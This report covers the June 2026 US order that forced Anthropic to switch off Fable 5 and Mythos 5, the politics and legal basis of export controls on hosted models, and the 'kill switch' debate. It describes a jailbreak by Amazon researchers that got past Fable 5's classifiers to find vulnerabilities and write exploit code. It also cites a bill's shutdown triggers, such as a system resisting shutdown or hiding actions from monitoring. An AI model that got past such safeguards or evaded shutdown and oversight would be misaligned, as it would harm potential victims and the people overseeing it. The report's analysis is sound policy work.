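# Government restrictions on access to frontier AI models and the fear of an American "kill switch"

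## What it means to switch off access to an AI model

Government restrictions on access to frontier AI models are the orders, licences and agreements that a state uses to decide who may use the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Most of these systems run on servers controlled by a few American companies, and people elsewhere use them over the internet. A government with authority over those companies can therefore cut off users abroad without acting outside its own borders. Critics, many of them European, call this power a "kill switch".

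On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, an American AI developer, that it could no longer provide its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to any foreign person without a licence. Rasser (2026) recounts in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the company concluded it had to switch both models off for everyone. As a result, the public had no access to Fable 5 for 18 days.

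As of late 2026, American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, make the leading frontier models, and Chinese companies come second. Anyone can download the best-known Chinese models, Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi. In *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, Reiners (2026) judges them comparable in performance to American models and much cheaper to run, though the size of any gap depends on the task and the measure.

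### How a hosted model reaches its user

A frontier AI model consists mostly of billions of numbers, called weights, which the developer's computers adjust during training until the model gives useful answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the weights and the architecture, the plan that fixes how the calculation runs, as together making up the entire working model. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can therefore run their own copy, as the law professor Alan Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

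Developers of the most expensive models mostly keep the weights private and sell access to the models. These are called hosted models, because the weights stay on servers that belong to the developer or a cloud company. A customer opens an account with one of those companies and writes a prompt, which is a question or instruction in ordinary language. An app or website sends the prompt to a data centre with proof of the customer's account. Software there checks the account and passes the prompt to the model, chips calculate an answer (a step called inference), and the server sends the answer back. Businesses often have their own software send prompts through an API, or application programming interface, instead of having a person type them into a chat window.

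Very little passes between the user and the provider. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing arm, published a sample request for Fable 5 that specifies a data centre region, the model, the prompt and a maximum reply length. The user receives text and never sees the weights, architecture or source code, as the Harvard Law Review essay points out. Whether this exchange counts as an "export" under American law is unsettled. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology".

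Customers of a hosted model depend on its provider for every answer. Even after a year of daily use, a customer has the old answers and whatever software they built around the model, but no part of the model. If the provider stops responding, that software stops working or switches to another model. Customers of firms that build products on someone else's model are in the same position, and may not know which model they depend on.

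### Who can stop access, and at what point

The developer has the most ways to restrict access to a model. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Congressman Ted Lieu introduced in July, lists several. It would require large providers to be able to stop inference altogether, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. It also lists milder steps: slowing the rate of answers, reducing the computing power a model gets, disabling one capability, or moving customers back to an earlier version. A provider can also restrict individual models without affecting the rest. In June, Anthropic told customers in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that every model other than Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would stay available.

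Cloud companies that resell a model are a second point of control. AWS (2026) offered Fable 5 through Amazon Bedrock, its own service for running models, and through a platform that Anthropic operates while AWS handles billing and login. When the order came, AWS announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to both models "for all users in all regions" (Reuters, *AWS- Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5*). AWS customers can choose a region to keep their data in a given place, but using a nearby data centre did not protect their access, because the right to run the model came from the developer.

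Resellers also have to switch a model back on. Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026) reports that Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, while AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft's Foundry service were still working to restore it. A business that bought through a reseller could wait longer than one that bought directly from Anthropic.

The remaining controls apply to particular customers, and companies used them routinely long before June. The simplest is the account, which a provider can open or close individually. Providers can also restrict access by region. OpenAI's *Supported countries and territories* lists the places from which people may use its services, and warns that the company may block or suspend accounts used from anywhere else. Anthropic offers its Claude chatbot only to customers who are physically in a supported region. Payment details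 provide a further check, because Anthropic expects the billing address of a customer's card to match the card's country of origin and to be in a place it serves.

Since September 2025, Anthropic has also restricted access based on ownership. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars organisations that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported regions such as China, wherever those organisations operate.

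No government operates these controls. Washington orders a company to use them, and the company must work out which ones will satisfy the order. In June the letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, and Rozenshtein writes that within hours the company had pulled both models for everyone. It used the bluntest control, despite having many finer ones, because a user's location and nationality can differ.

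### Location is easy to check, nationality is not

A provider can make a fair guess at a user's location from the network address each request comes from, and can check it against the billing address and account records. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that Chinese researchers and company experts get around location checks by using American models through overseas proxies, intermediary computers that make a request appear to come from another country. Anthropic said it introduced the ownership rule because firms from restricted countries were getting access through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. Still, a location block stops most ordinary users in a country, costs little, and takes effect quickly.

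According to Anthropic, the June order covered any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign staff. American export rules treat anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident as foreign. Such an order therefore covers a Canadian in Boston on a student visa but not an American on holiday in Berlin. Blocking access by location would misclassify both. Checking passports would not be enough either, since an Indian citizen with permanent residence in the United States counts as a domestic user.

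Anthropic does have a way to check identity, but it is far from a nationality filter. *Identity verification on Claude*, published by Anthropic, explains that a user holds a physical government document up to a camera, sometimes takes a selfie, and usually finishes in under five minutes. The company asks for this only in "a few use cases". It accepts driving licences, which prove identity but ordinarily don't show citizenship. *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*, from the trade site Gadget Review, reports that the policy applies to individual consumer accounts but not to business plans or API customers.

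The gap for business accounts is probably harder to close. A consumer account usually belongs to one person, who could in principle produce a document, while a corporate account may cover thousands of people. Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian technology company that has a partnership with Anthropic, plans to give Claude to 50,000 of its employees across 56 countries, and the provider has no direct dealings with most people in that position. Where a customer has built a public product on the API, the users are the customer's own customers. To filter by nationality, the provider would need every such business to collect and vouch for its users' status. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, advises developers and their customers to consider whether they now need controls of that sort.

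Some observers suspect other motives behind the total shutdown. Reddie remarks in passing that it may also have served a political purpose for Anthropic. *AI has granted America vast new powers*, an editorial in The Straits Times, supposes that the administration wanted the models off for everyone and used the rule on foreigners to do it. These are guesses about intentions, and whichever is right, sorting individual users by passport remains a practical obstacle. When Commerce partly relaxed the order in late June, it avoided this obstacle by approving a list of named organisations for Mythos 5, including their foreign employees. Lists of this kind are the core of what officials call trusted-partner access.

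### What changes when users hold the weights

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. A company or government that has downloaded one of these open-weight models can run it on its own machines, without an account and without sending prompts to the developer. Reddie concludes that nobody can practically contain the distribution of such a model once its developer has published it. A government could order the developer to take down the download page, but the copies people already have would keep working.

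The developer can still decline to publish the next version, or a state can forbid it to. MacCarthy reports that China is moving towards requiring its most capable models to stay closed and available only to approved users. Anyone with an old copy then has a model that works as well as ever but slowly falls behind newer ones. That hardly matters for many uses, but it may matter a good deal in computer security. The Straits Times editorial explains that a defender still using version 4 can lose to an attacker with version 5 because of a single flaw that only the newer model finds.

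A user who downloads the weights also needs chips, electricity and staff who can run the system. Many customers of open-weight models instead pay a host to run them. Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, according to the analyst Paul Kedrosky, whom MacCarthy cites. Customers there depend on a provider too, but if they lose one host of an open-weight model, they can move to another with the same weights or set up their own. With a closed model, the developer decides whether there is any host at all.

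### Three things people call a "kill switch"

In this report, switching off access to an AI model means that a state orders a provider to stop serving the model to users abroad. The order relies on law and on the provider's compliance. People use the same words for two other things, which raise different questions.

A remote-disable function is a feature in hardware or software that lets its maker, or someone who has gained the maker's powers, turn the product off from a distance after the customer has it. The anti-theft lock on a mobile phone is one example. Engineers can examine a given chip or program for such a feature. A hosted model does not need one, because the customer never has a copy of the model.

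The other is an emergency shutdown of an AI system that misbehaves. Under Lieu's bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act after, for example, a system had interfered with an instruction to shut it down, hidden its actions from monitoring, or unintentionally caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The order would depend on what the system did, not on its users' nationality. The details are unsettled even among people who take the danger seriously. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier and Lisa Klaassen (2026) object that it remains unclear who would decide, what would be shut down and when that would be justified.

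In practice the meanings blur, partly because the same controls can serve different purposes. A company that can cut off all access to a dangerous system in an emergency can cut off foreign access to a safe one just as quickly. An opinion piece in CyberScoop opposes Lieu's bill partly for this reason, arguing that it would reinforce European fears that Washington can shut down American technology at will.

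The confusion also leads the two sides of the transatlantic argument to argue about different things. After the June order, Christophe Grudler, a French member of the European Parliament, said that the United States "holds a real 'kill-switch'" over essential technologies, meaning a power that Washington had just used. A State Department cable of 16 July gave American diplomats the reply that there is no government "magic button". Reuters reviewed the cable, and The Straits Times' *Marco Rubio tells diplomats to play down talk of American tech* carried the report. Taken literally, the reply denies that a device exists, but Grudler was complaining about an order, which doesn't require one.

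## The 18-day shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

When the June order came, Anthropic was already fighting the US government in court. Earlier in 2026, the company and the Pentagon had fallen out over a contract. Pentagon officials wanted the right to use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted written exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance inside the United States. In February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the models, and in early March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk". *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) explains that this label requires the military to stop using the company's models and forbids defence contractors to use them on government work. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that officials had never before applied the label to an American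 business. Anthropic challenged it in federal court.

Relations improved for a while in April, when Anthropic introduced the first Mythos model. Mythos can find unknown flaws in software and combine them into a working attack, and Anthropic judged it too dangerous to release to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, the company gave it only to selected organisations so that they could repair their own software before attackers had similar tools. The first 12 partners were all American technology or financial firms, and about 40 more American software companies followed.

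Herrera and Nolan report that the administration approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations for the programme, many of them overseas. The company later told officials it had added about 50 more. According to The Washington Post, one of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company quickly cut off a global telecommunications firm when the government asked. SK Telecom, the firm named in press reports, said there was no basis for linking it with China. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls on Anthropic before Fable 5 came out.

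### One model, two levels of safeguard

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5, which has the stronger safeguards, went to the general public, and Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive security work. When Fable 5 users asked about certain cybersecurity or biology topics, Anthropic's software passed the question to an older model, Opus 4.8, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

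A jailbreak of Fable 5 alarmed people because anyone who got past all of its safeguards would, in effect, be using Mythos. The most important safeguard was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look harmful. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A user who fooled the classifiers slightly would usually get through only requests in this margin, which are still some distance from anything dangerous. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

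Before the launch, Anthropic's staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total trying to break the safeguards. Anthropic said nobody found a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities at once. The company also warned that narrower jailbreaks would turn up, because no developer knows how to prevent them all.

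It is less clear how much Washington had agreed to. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told officials the release date several times and they had not objected. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report published by Dawn, cites a person close to the company who made the stronger claim that the government had approved the release. Both claims come from unnamed sources on Anthropic's side.

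### Amazon's report and the order of 12 June

Within two days, researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed some of its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors with at least $13 billion in the company, promptly told Anthropic about the problem.

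According to Herrera and Nolan's two sources familiar with Amazon, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on Thursday 11 June, during a scheduled call about something else. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the danger that AI-assisted attacks posed to the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent that day and told him that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the frontier models, including those from other companies. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a different account from an unnamed Politico source, who said that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Axios reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

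Accounts of what happened on Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours, from early in the day, trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic told the same reporters that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. The accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because Anthropic's side complains that nobody had previously told the company of a threat to national security, which doesn't rule out earlier, milder conversations.

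In Anthropic's account, the 90-minute deadline came with the phone call, though people often describe it as the time the company had to obey the export order. The deadline would have run out at 2:30 p.m., but Anthropic kept the models running, and the letter arrived nearly three hours later, at 5:21 p.m. Users lost access at about 10 p.m., a little over four and a half hours after the letter arrived.

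Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had signed the "is informed" letter, which the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses to tell a single company that it now needs a licence for a given export. Such letters take effect immediately, without public rulemaking. The licence requirement also covered deemed exports, which are releases to foreigners inside the United States. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company failed to comply.

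Reporters who saw the letter differed on how much Lutnick explained. In Bloomberg's account, reprinted by News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Reuters reported that the letter did give a reason, which was officials' fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get hold of the models. Both readings are probably fair, because Lutnick named a kind of risk that export law recognises but offered no facts about how Fable 5 or Mythos 5 created it. Anthropic complained about this lack of detail that night. The letter's text appears to have become public by 16 June, when the news aggregator PULSE listed *Read the Lutnick Letter That Led Anthropic to Disable Mythos* (2026).

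### Rival accounts of why officials acted

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and presidential adviser, gave the administration's fullest explanation in a post on X the day after the shutdown. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, and that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, "Dario refused," and the administration then issued the order "reluctantly" (New Kerala, 2026). Sacks could not see how Anthropic could promote Mythos as a cyberweapon and then call a jailbreak of it minor. He wanted the company to fix the problem so that Fable 5 could return.

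Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* reports a second reason for the order. An unnamed official also described a jailbreak and a failed attempt to get Anthropic to pause, but said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. If that was the purpose, no repair to Fable 5 would have been enough. The order was meant to force a repair in Sacks's account and to buy time in the official's. The outcome fits either account, since the controls ended within a few weeks and after Anthropic had changed its safeguards.

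Anthropic called the affair a misunderstanding. In its 12 June statement, the company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which had revealed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process. The statement did not mention that Fable 5 had written code to demonstrate an exploit, which the company acknowledged on 30 June.

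None of these accounts describes Anthropic agreeing to withdraw Fable 5 before the letter came. Amodei argued on the phone that the bypass was narrow, and officials disagreed. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have come if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. So the two sides mostly agree on the sequence of events but disagree about how serious the jailbreak was and whether Anthropic had a fair chance to respond.

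There is little evidence for a fourth explanation, that officials acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) attributed this to one person familiar with the matter and noted that it was unclear which group this was, how it had got in and how the White House knew. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that officials had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak and the export controls. Two weeks later the same outlet described the concern more mildly, saying that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, apparently the Korean telecommunications firm. That version overlaps with the Post's reporting and is easier to believe. It would also explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which the public could not use.

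Critics suspected that a grudge from the Pentagon dispute was behind the order. Dean Ball, a policy expert who served briefly in the Trump administration, said he could not tell whether it was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". Sacks denied any connection, but he was not neutral, having earlier accused Anthropic of being "woke" and of frightening people about AI to shape regulation to its advantage. However, the warning came from one of Anthropic's investors, and the government soon asked for limits on a rival's model too. The hostility therefore seems more likely to explain why talks broke down so quickly than why the order was issued.

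No named official answered questions in public until July, when Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). When Representative Pramila Jayapal asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre for AI models. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order, and said the rules did not require them to. Government testers had worked with the model before its release, but they can't have had long to examine Amazon's findings, because little more than a day passed between Jassy's talk with Bessent and Lutnick's letter.

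### Two weeks of negotiation

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. That day more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. On Monday the company's engineers met National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials at the Commerce Department. The talks had ended by Tuesday with the controls still in place. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many AI security specialists say no one knows how to build.

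On 18 June, Representatives Sam Liccardo, Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Ted Lieu, two Democrats and two Republicans, sent Lutnick twelve questions, which Liccardo's office published as *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked what facts the order was based on and whether other available models, including open-weight ones, had the same abilities. They also asked when the problem was first raised with Anthropic, whether officials had asked for a voluntary pause, and who would decide when access could return. They requested a reply by 26 June.

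That day Lutnick eased the order. He wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. The partners were named in an annex to the letter. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that they included more than 100 American institutions, among them major companies and government agencies. Anthropic's own foreign staff also regained access to the model. Axios, which saw the letter, reports in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time" and to tighten the rules again.

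Fable 5 stayed off for a few days after Mythos 5, the version with weaker safeguards, came back into use. This order makes more sense if officials cared mainly about who was using the models than if they worried only about what each version could do. On the same day, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model to a short list of partners that the government had approved.

### Anthropic's tests and the new classifier

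When the controls ended on 30 June, Anthropic published its own examination of the Amazon report. It said many less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. In the one case where Fable 5 had written code to demonstrate an exploit, every model Anthropic tested produced the same demonstration. These were the three just named, GPT-5.4, and Anthropic's Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, which belongs to its smallest and cheapest line. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had unlocked only routine defensive work that fell inside its safety margin.

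Anthropic ran these tests itself and badly needed this result. It did not say how many attempts each model took. The tests also don't show whether a more determined attacker could have taken the same technique further than Amazon's researchers did. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, reached a similar conclusion after reading the Amazon report, though it was Anthropic that showed it to her. She told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report's contents, and that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders normally ask. Sacks had written that neither the trusted partner nor the government shared Anthropic's view that the jailbreak wasn't serious.

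Anthropic changed its safeguards anyway. It worked closely with the government to train a new classifier that recognises the behaviour Amazon had reported, and says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only the reported technique, not jailbreaks that are still undiscovered. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic gave no figure for these false alarms.

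The company also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic's summary of their view is accurate, it is awkward for the administration, because the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards in place when Lutnick sent his first letter. A few weeks later, Kessler cited CAISI as the part of the department that assesses such risks. The safeguards could be strong and still leave a risk that officials won't accept.

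Part of the problem was that there was no agreed way to rate the severity of a jailbreak. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. In a post after the models came back, Anthropic set out five levels, from informational to critical, and four things to score: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily an attacker could learn of it. A jailbreak that scores zero on the first is rated informational without further scoring. Judging by Anthropic's own tests, the bypass that led to Fable 5's shutdown would probably score at or near zero. Anthropic clearly has an interest in such a rule, but it is sensible to measure a jailbreak against what attackers can already do.

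### The terms of the return

On 30 June, Lutnick wrote to Brown again and withdrew all the controls of 12 June. A licence was "no longer required" to export, re-export or transfer either model, including for deemed exports. Fox Business's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him as basing the decision on BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, meaning the risk that they reach users whom the government wants to keep away from them. The German broadcaster DW, citing Reuters, which also saw the letter, reports that Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government.

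Anthropic set out its side of the bargain in more detail, under four headings:

- Designated government partners will get early access to any model that materially advances abilities relevant to national security. They can test the model and its safeguards before a broad release, and Anthropic's staff will work alongside them.
- The company will investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly and notify officials. It will share new safeguards for independent testing, and send the government its reports on threats before it publishes them.
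- Anthropic will set up teams to work on the government's security priorities, and provide a large amount of computing power for official testing and research.
- It will work with the government and other developers towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

By Anthropic's account, some of what it offered continued nearly two years of work with the government. The rest was new, and Anthropic made the offer while the release of its best product was at stake. Lutnick wrote on X that the department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5". The word "approve" is striking because the executive order on AI that Trump signed at the start of June only asks developers to share their models voluntarily before release.

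Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 took longer to return to all its previous users. Lutnick had dropped the licence requirement for both models, but Anthropic said on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the government to extend Mythos 5 to its other Glasswing partners in the United States and abroad.

At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera praised Anthropic's cooperation and asked what would make the next developer come forward, since the process was voluntary. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not come forward.

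## Whether US export law covers the use of a hosted model

The tools Kessler mentioned come from export control law, which Congress and BIS designed to control transfers of things such as machines, software and blueprints. In June, Lutnick applied that law to a service. Lawyers mostly accept that the government can restrict who receives a model's weights. They are much less sure that someone who types a question into a hosted model and reads the answer has received an export, and no court has ruled on the question.

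The main statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). Under it, BIS writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian products that also have military uses. Many of these products can be exported without a licence. An exporter needs one if BIS's control list restricts the item for that destination, if the exporter knows that the buyer or purpose is restricted, or if BIS notifies the exporter in writing that one is required, which is the route Lutnick used.

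### The two grounds in Lutnick's letter

The use of an "is informed" letter was not new in itself. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has used them fairly regularly to stop sales of semiconductors and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China who might be involved in weapons programmes. The letters stay private, but BIS often follows them with a public rule.

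The breadth of the June letter was new. Lutnick named no suspect customers and required a licence for any export of the two models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", in the wording that The Straits Times reprinted from Bloomberg. Anthropic's summary mentioned only foreign nationals, but this wording also covers exports to Americans abroad. If using the model counts as an export, the letter applied to an American using it on holiday in Berlin.

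According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an alert by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq, Lutnick cited two provisions. One is section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS require a licence for specific exports of any item covered by the regulations when there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach a "military-intelligence end use" or "end user" in a country of concern. These countries include China, Russia and Venezuela.

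Harvard Law Review points out a mismatch between the ban and its legal basis: the rule concerns the military intelligence services of a few states, but the ban covered Canadian programmers and German hospitals. Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models* notes that Lutnick did not mention cybersecurity, although a hacking risk had prompted the ban.

Commerce could argue that any foreign account might be a route to Chinese military intelligence, since the regulation also covers diversion through third parties and Chinese users already reach American models through intermediaries in other countries. But that reasoning would support a worldwide ban on almost any online product. It also gives no reason to treat a foreigner in Ohio as a greater risk than an American in Singapore.

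The other provision is 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), the part of ECRA that allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. It fits the subject better, since a frontier model is plainly an emerging technology and the provision isn't limited to a list of countries, but its procedural requirements are a difficulty. In their letter of 18 June, which Rep. Liccardo's office published, the House members asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that, in their reading, the section requires before officials single out a technology for control. Kessler later claimed that other departments did not have to review the order, which fits an ordinary "is informed" letter better than an interim control on an emerging technology.

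Both provisions also assume that a model is an item covered by the EAR and that giving someone access to it is an export. Mayer Brown's lawyers call both assumptions novel.

### Export, release and deemed export

Under the EAR, an export ordinarily means sending or taking an item out of the United States. Releasing controlled "technology" or source code to a foreign person inside the country also counts, and is called a deemed export. The law treats it as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. For example, an engineer in Ohio who gives controlled blueprints to an Indian colleague on a work visa is treated as having exported them to India.

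The second case depends on the meaning of "release". BIS explained in a 2016 rule, which the Harvard essay discusses, that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release. Potential access doesn't count, because it does not reveal the underlying technology. The recipient must learn something about how the controlled item works.

On this definition, someone who uses Fable 5 through a chat window seems to receive nothing controlled, since they see only its answers. This resembles cloud computing, where a customer rents time on someone else's machines. BIS had advised companies that the EAR did not cover the service of supplying computing power, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS reasoned that the provider ships no commodity, software or technology to the user. Rozenshtein adds that export controls have not traditionally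 covered foreigners who use American software over the internet.

Using a hosted model is much like renting computing power, except that the customer relies on the provider's model instead of their own program, and its answers may include knowledge the customer did not have. BIS's advice therefore supports the claim that the customer doesn't receive the model, but it says little about whether the answers might be controlled.

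Gizmodo quotes Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former senior policy adviser at Commerce now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who thought Lutnick's letter was "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all". If he is right, Anthropic could have kept serving customers and restricted only its foreign staff. Commerce evidently read the letter more broadly. When Lutnick eased the order on 26 June, he waived the licence requirement for named organisations and their foreign employees, who were waiting to use Mythos 5, not to receive its weights. The waiver shows what Commerce meant but not whether the law allowed it, and Anthropic had little reason to test that while threatened with penalties.

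### Two arguments for treating access as an export

Distillation gives the government one argument that export law covers hosted models. In distillation, someone sends a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train their own model. Anthropic has often warned that foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek in China, have extracted abilities from its models this way. The Commerce Department could say that access lets a determined user obtain much of the technology, even if the weights never leave the server.

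The Harvard essay answers by comparing access to a model with access to object code. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run object code, which people generally can't. The EAR leave object code out of the definition of a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can, with much effort, reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the essay argues, access to a model shouldn't count as a release just because someone could distill the model.

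This objection works for foreigners inside the United States but is weaker for those abroad, because the exclusion applies only to deemed exports, and a company that sends object code out of the country has still exported software. For users abroad, the stronger objection to the distillation argument is that cutting them all off would be disproportionate. Distillation takes a very large number of questions, so it might justify limits on heavy or suspicious accounts, but it is a poor reason to cut off someone who asks ten questions a day.

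Rozenshtein suggests a better argument, based on the model's answers. The EAR define "technology" to include information necessary for the development or use of items the rules cover. Those items include equipment and software for carrying out cyberattacks. If Mythos tells a foreign user how to build such software, the answer may be controlled technology. It would clearly have been released, because the user has the text on the screen.

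This argument's weakness is that it covers some answers but not the model. Most answers, such as a recipe or a summary of a contract, are not controlled technology. The Harvard authors object that Lutnick wrote about the models, not particular answers, and did not say which controlled items the answers might help someone develop. They add that answers nobody has requested yet look like the "potential access" that BIS said was not a release.

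Rozenshtein argues that a ban on all foreign use would have to be preventive, on the ground that the company's filters can't be trusted to stop dangerous answers. The legal argument would then depend on the disputed facts of June. The government had little to control if Anthropic's classifiers reliably blocked attack code, but its argument would be much stronger, at least for Fable 5, if Amazon's bypass had opened up serious hacking abilities. The argument is probably strongest for Mythos 5, which had weaker safeguards by design, but the government had largely approved the organisations using it.

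### An engineer, a customer in Berlin and a visa holder in Texas

A Canadian engineer at Anthropic's American offices might use the model's weights directly in her job. Rozenshtein calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls because they are the technology itself, and the Harvard paper also says that access to them is probably a release. Anthropic would then be making a deemed export to Canada and could need a licence. Section 744.22 is an awkward fit even here, since Canada is hardly a country of concern. Rozenshtein also warns that the deemed export rule could keep away the researchers needed to fix a dangerous model and make it harder for American laboratories to recruit abroad. A foreign colleague in the sales department who only uses the chatbot is in the same legal position as a customer.

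A German architect using a paid account in Berlin, for example, is outside the United States, so nothing she receives there can be a deemed export. The question is then whether a controlled item has crossed the border to reach her. The model normally stays on an American server, and only an answer about building regulations is sent to Berlin. If the provider runs a copy in a German data centre, someone has exported the weights, and BIS could have required a licence for that, but the architect still doesn't receive them. To treat her use as an export, Commerce would have to persuade a court that access alone is an export or that her answers contain controlled technology.

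The government's case is weakest against someone like an Indian nurse who works in Texas on a visa. Nothing leaves the country when he uses the chatbot, so the government must rely on a deemed export, which requires a release of technology or source code. If there was no release, the Harvard authors write, Commerce had no authority to restrict him. The exception is again the rare answer that is itself controlled, such as the source code of an attack tool.

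The letter's legal basis was therefore strongest for a small number of Anthropic's own engineers, who were among the first people Lutnick exempted.

### Published software, sanctions and the control list

Anthropic had one more possible defence. Section 734.7 of the EAR excludes software that its owner has published, and the Harvard essay calls this a "plausible out" for the company. Fable 5 had been on sale to the general public for three days when the letter arrived. However, the public could only use the model. Nobody outside the company and its hosts could download it, and publishing an open-weight model means letting people download it. The defence works better as a reply to the government's own theory, because customers never received the weights, and if access is the export, Anthropic had offered it to nearly anyone who signed up. The defence would not help with Mythos 5, which was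 never public.

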